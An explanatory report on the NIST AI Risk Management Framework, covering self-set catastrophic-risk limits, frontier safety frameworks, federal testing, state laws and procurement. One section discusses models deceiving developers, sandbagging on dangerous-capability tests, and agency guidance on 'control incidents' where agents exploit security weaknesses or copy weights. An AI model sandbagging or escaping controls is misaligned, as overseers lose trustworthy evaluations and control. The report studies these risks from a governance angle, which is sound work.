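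There is also a principled case for leaving the limit to lawmakers. How large a chance of mass death a society should accept in return for better medicines or faster growth is a political question, and NIST is an unelected measurement agency. A limit set by NIST could also go out of date quickly, or companies could treat it as permission to go right up to it. This case would be stronger if lawmakers had set a limit. Until they do, the developer chooses it, and most of the people at risk have no say.

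### What developers commit to when they set their own limits

The AI RMF relies on organisations to assess themselves. The best evidence of how self-assessment works at the frontier comes from developers' published safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risk, separate from the RMF. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion and gave reasons for each score.

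Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, a problem shared by NIST's "catastrophic". Most used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over important steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking any commitment. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

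Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies' documents contained commitments. They did not assess the quality of those commitments or the companies' conduct, so the figures don't measure how safe the companies are. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this paper. The benchmark compares a young industry with the practices of much older ones.

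The same study offers some support for self-assessment. Its defenders can argue that developers know their models best, and that a voluntary system lets them try out practices before anyone is sure enough to require them. A company that adopted all the best practices from among the 12 companies would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so much better commitments are evidently feasible. But most companies had not adopted those practices. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the best practices together would score 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Scientific difficulty can't explain that gap, because appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors needs no scientific breakthrough.

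### Deception, loss of control and danger inside the laboratory

Version 1.0 describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system and, as Chin notes, does not prescribe particular types of risk. It contains little about models that deceive their developers or escape their control. NIST's generative profile doesn't fill this gap, because NIST limited it to risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Developers had not filled it either. Stelling and colleagues found that, for loss of control, they mostly described research directions instead of measures they would take.

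The framework's defenders can argue that its general outcomes already apply, since lifecycle testing and the shutdown mechanisms of Manage 2.4 are as relevant to a training run as to a finished product. This argument is stronger for shutdown than for testing. The employer could trust its fairness test because the screener could not recognise the test and behave differently. If a model can sandbag, a low score on a dangerous-capability test may show only how it behaves when it detects a test, yet the developer bases every decision under Manage on that score.

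### Where US work on frontier risk now happens

NIST now does much of its work on these problems outside the AI RMF, at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It tests models directly, whereas the framework guides organisations in assessing themselves. NIST lists evaluations in 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to test them.

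In October 2026 the centre published guidance on dangers inside AI laboratories with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, which includes notifying the government.

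The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one.

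The three agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. They advise developers to restrict agents' network access, watch for channels an agent could use to copy model weights, and build ways to stop an agent's activity quickly. This advice is far more specific than Manage 2.4. But the agencies tie the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a developer that organises its work by the AI RMF has to match them to the AI RMF's subcategories itself.

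More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. It identifies future work, including new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

The centre is also working on how to measure the CBRN risk that the generative profile describes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. An uplift study is closer to NIST's 2024 concern because it tests how much a model helps people, while a benchmark tests the model alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on such evaluations, Special Publication 2400-801, open for comment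 until 22 February 2027.

Uplift is usually measured with a randomised trial, a method that *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 100 without it, and 40 of the first group succeed against 25 of the second. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28, so the model might make hardly any difference or might double the success rate. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use a harmless task and have to argue that it is similar enough. A developer that wants to use uplift as its threshold for stopping would have to decide beforehand how to act on a result this uncertain.

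An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework, separate from the AI RMF, that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what findings would lead the administration to hold a model back.

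## Using the framework in law, procurement and international compliance

Legislators can cite the AI RMF in a statute, either requiring its use or making its use a defence. Judges can accept it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and customers can write it into a contract. Its legal force depends on the exact wording, and commentators have sometimes overstated that force.

### Colorado's defence and its repeal

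Colorado went furthest with the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which cited the framework twice. The act covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions such as hiring. Organisations deploying these systems had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for AI management systems) or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

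The second citation was in an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability even if the accusation is true. To use it, a company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise comply with a recognised framework. A company that learned of its violation from the attorney general could not have used the defence, even if it had an excellent risk programme.

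A company could use the AI RMF *or* ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide for its risk programme, but the act's defence required compliance with the AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001. Read literally, this meant that NIST's framework was not enough by itself, although a company could rely on a different framework at least as strict as the act. The company also had the burden of proof, and the defence applied only to actions by the attorney general.

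Nobody ever used it, because the act was replaced before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the original was too restrictive.

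The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't mention NIST. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). If the employer with the résumé screener hired in Colorado, it would have to tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language what part the software played. Rejected applicants could correct wrong personal data. Where commercially reasonable, they could also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to overrule the software and doesn't simply defer to it.

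The employer would no longer need a risk management programme or an annual impact assessment. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the loss of these requirements and of the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Existing discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new act is not a defence to it.

Work done under the framework would still help. The appeals process from Manage 4.1 could become the human review, and the employer's log of vendor updates could form part of the records it must keep for three years. But the new act restricts risk transfer, one of the options in Manage 1.3. A contract that made the vendor pay for the employer's own unlawful discrimination would generally be void, though the employer could still buy insurance.

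### What the Texas defence requires

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, is now the clearest example of a state law that rewards use of NIST's guidance. It covers the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI, which would presumably include the AI RMF itself.

Under the statute, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review process *and* substantially complies with the profile or another recognised framework. A defendant that discovers the violation through red-teaming or feedback gets the same protection without following any framework. DLA Piper (2025) instead presents substantial compliance with the profile as a separate safe harbour. A court might adopt that looser reading, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

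The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act also prohibits less than its title might suggest. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The employer's ratio of 0.70 would therefore not establish a violation. A company would presumably know its own intent without an internal review, so the defence may matter most when an employee has acted without management's knowledge.

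Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. A company that does so, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat avoids the lawsuit, even if it has not used the NIST framework. The defence is therefore most useful for violations that cannot be cured, which carry a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000.

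### Weaker references in other states

Montana applies the framework to critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest version of the AI RMF, an ISO standard (misnumbered as "ISO/IEC 4200") or another recognised framework. A deployer could consider NIST's advice, reject parts of it for good reasons and still comply. The law requires the policy to be developed after deployment, whereas NIST wants organisations to map the risks before they decide to go ahead.

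According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, California requires developers of frontier models to publish whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. New York requires them to describe how they handle such standards. These disclosure laws let outsiders compare a developer's promises with its conduct, but following the AI RMF doesn't give a developer legal protection under them. Fryc also describes proposals that would give the framework more legal weight. Under Washington's House Bill 2157, for example, a company that follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to comply with the statute.

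### The framework as evidence in court

A court can consider the framework in a negligence case even if no statute cites it. The court must decide whether the company took reasonable care, and courts often admit industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence, though not as conclusive proof. An injured person might point to a recommended test that the company skipped, and the company might point to the tests it ran.

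Fryc goes further and argues that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. Fryc cites decisions involving defendants such as a school district and a cruise line for the general rule, and decisions involving carmakers and a tyre company on punitive damages. These decisions make it plausible that a court would treat the AI RMF in the same way, but in none of them did a court do so.

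Courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that followed industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. If the employer recorded its screener's higher rejection rate for qualified women as a residual risk under Manage 1.4, accepted the risk and did nothing more, a claimant's lawyer could use that record to prove the employer knew. Leaving the risk out of the record would be worse for the applicants, and probably for the employer too if other evidence came to light. It would be safer for the employer to record both the risk and what it did about it.

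### Federal agencies and procurement

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 promoted the framework inside the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the framework remained in place because NIST had issued it under the 2020 Act, as voluntary guidance. Members of both parties had also introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, in the Senate in November 2023 and in the House in January 2024, to make the framework binding on agencies. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

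In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its earlier guidance with memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it in use. They also had to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver. These requirements resemble the NIST framework's Map, Measure and Manage functions, but the obligation to follow them comes from OMB.

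The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covered purchasing, including data rights and dependence on a single vendor. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, required agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models.

Procurement is also moving towards direct testing. On 18 March 2026 NIST announced a partnership between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government. CAISI will help to write guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA expects help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks and with hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The agreement supports USAi, a platform on which agencies try out generative AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*. A vendor's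 policy documents would not show how its system performs in such tests, though an agency would still need something like Map to decide which tests suit its use.

Private buyers can make the framework binding by contract, but a clause that only requires the vendor to "follow the AI RMF" gives them little to enforce, because the vendor can choose its own outcomes and tolerances. The employer would do better to cite version 1.0 and Measure 2.11, require a ratio of shortlisting rates of at least 0.80, and state who runs the test and what happens if the screener fails.

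*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) calls the framework widely adopted, but the number of organisations using it is difficult to establish because there is no certificate to count. A useful survey would need a stated method for selecting respondents and a definition of "use", which could mean testing systems or citing NIST in a policy.

### Following risk assessment across five documents

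International companies often face several frameworks at once and use crosswalks to avoid repeating work. NIST publishes crosswalks between the AI RMF and international standards. The table shows how one requirement, risk assessment, appears in five documents.

| Document | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Systematic risk management at each phase of the lifecycle | Not legally binding |
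| AI RMF, Map 5.1 | An estimate of the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Voluntary; no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Identification, analysis and evaluation of AI risks, following ISO 31000 | Voluntary guidance; no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1 | A defined process for assessing risk, and assessment of impacts on people and society | Voluntary; accredited bodies certify |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | A continuous process to identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Binding for high-risk systems |

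The employer's Map 5.1 record of how qualified women could lose interviews would be useful evidence under all five, but it would not satisfy all of them. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would want to see that the employer has a repeatable process for assessing risk and follows it for its other AI systems too. The resulting certificate, typically valid for three years with annual checks, covers the organisation's management system, so it does not show that the screener is fair.

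The EU AI Act lists software for screening job applicants as a high-risk use. Dhiman points out that the Act classifies systems largely by such lists, whereas organisations using the AI RMF are meant to measure risk in context. A low risk estimate under Map 5.1 would therefore not usually exempt such software from the Act.

Article 9 also puts the duty on the provider, which here is normally the vendor. The employer has separate duties as the deployer, and its assessment cannot replace the vendor's. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider first judges what is acceptable, but unlike an organisation setting its risk tolerance under the AI RMF, it may have to defend that judgement to a regulator with power to act.

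Dhiman argues that ordinary crosswalks hide these differences in legal status, in who or what is governed, and in the idea of risk. A matching row shows that two documents cover the same subject, so a team can reuse its data and test results, but someone still has to check each document's requirements.

Companies have more time to do this than the Act originally allowed. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. According to Dhiman, the rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

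### The politics of the revision

The framework's text is also changing. The AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion could affect the executive summary as well as the workforce provisions in Govern 3. In the summary, NIST wrote that AI can drive "inclusive economic growth", warned that uncontrolled systems can worsen "inequitable" outcomes, and made sustainability a core concept of responsible AI. The subcategory closest to climate change is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation more fully, under information integrity, but NIST's account of the instruction refers only to version 1.0 of the framework.

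NIST therefore has to decide how broadly to read its instructions. It could delete only Govern 3's wording on workforce diversity and a few phrases elsewhere, or it could make broader edits that remove references to environmental harm and weaken the material on fairness.

The administration argues that government should protect free speech and buy AI that reflects objective truth instead of "social engineering agendas". On this view, a federal document that treats misinformation as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions, and one that recommends diverse teams promotes a contested political programme while presenting it as engineering.

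Critics object that deleting subjects for political reasons is itself ideological and makes a technical document less complete. A model can generate a false medical claim whatever its user's politics, and developers need a word for that risk. Critics also fear that organisations will test less for discrimination if NIST stops discussing it.

The administration's argument is strongest against Govern 3, since a diverse team is one means of finding risks and NIST could recommend others. The argument is much weaker against measuring unequal results. The screener's ratio of 0.70 is a fact about the software that an employer needs to know, whether its concern is equity, legal exposure or missing good candidates. Congress also required NIST to define fairness and bias, so the Action Plan alone gives NIST no clear authority to drop them.

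On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile of the framework on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators to specific risk management practices. In Montana, such a profile could influence what counts as a "reasonable" policy, even though the statute refers only to the framework.

### When a cited text changes

The name may change as well. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new non-statutory documents. According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new term covers the existing statutory definition of AI, and earlier regulations, contracts and technical documents stay as they are. The order therefore doesn't change which systems federal law covers, but it starts work on a new definition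 for Congress to consider. Wiley warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws and industry standards.

A NIST revision would affect Texas and Montana law without a vote in either legislature, because both states' statutes cite the latest version. If NIST deleted a subcategory, a Montana operator would no longer have to consider it. If NIST added a demanding test to the Generative AI Profile, a Texas company relying on the profile might need to run it. Citing the latest version keeps the law current, but it also lets a federal agency, acting on a president's instructions, change the meaning of a state statute. Some state courts have treated the automatic adoption of an outside body's future rules as an unlawful delegation of legislative power.

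The Texas act cites the profile by title, so if NIST replaced it with a "Super Intelligence" profile, a litigant could dispute whether the new document was the most recent version. A court would probably look at the substance, particularly if NIST described the document as a successor. The act also doesn't specify whether "most recent" refers to the date of the violation, its discovery or the trial, and it gives companies no grace period to adapt to a new version. A company that wants the defence should keep a dated copy of each version it followed and record when it moved to the next.
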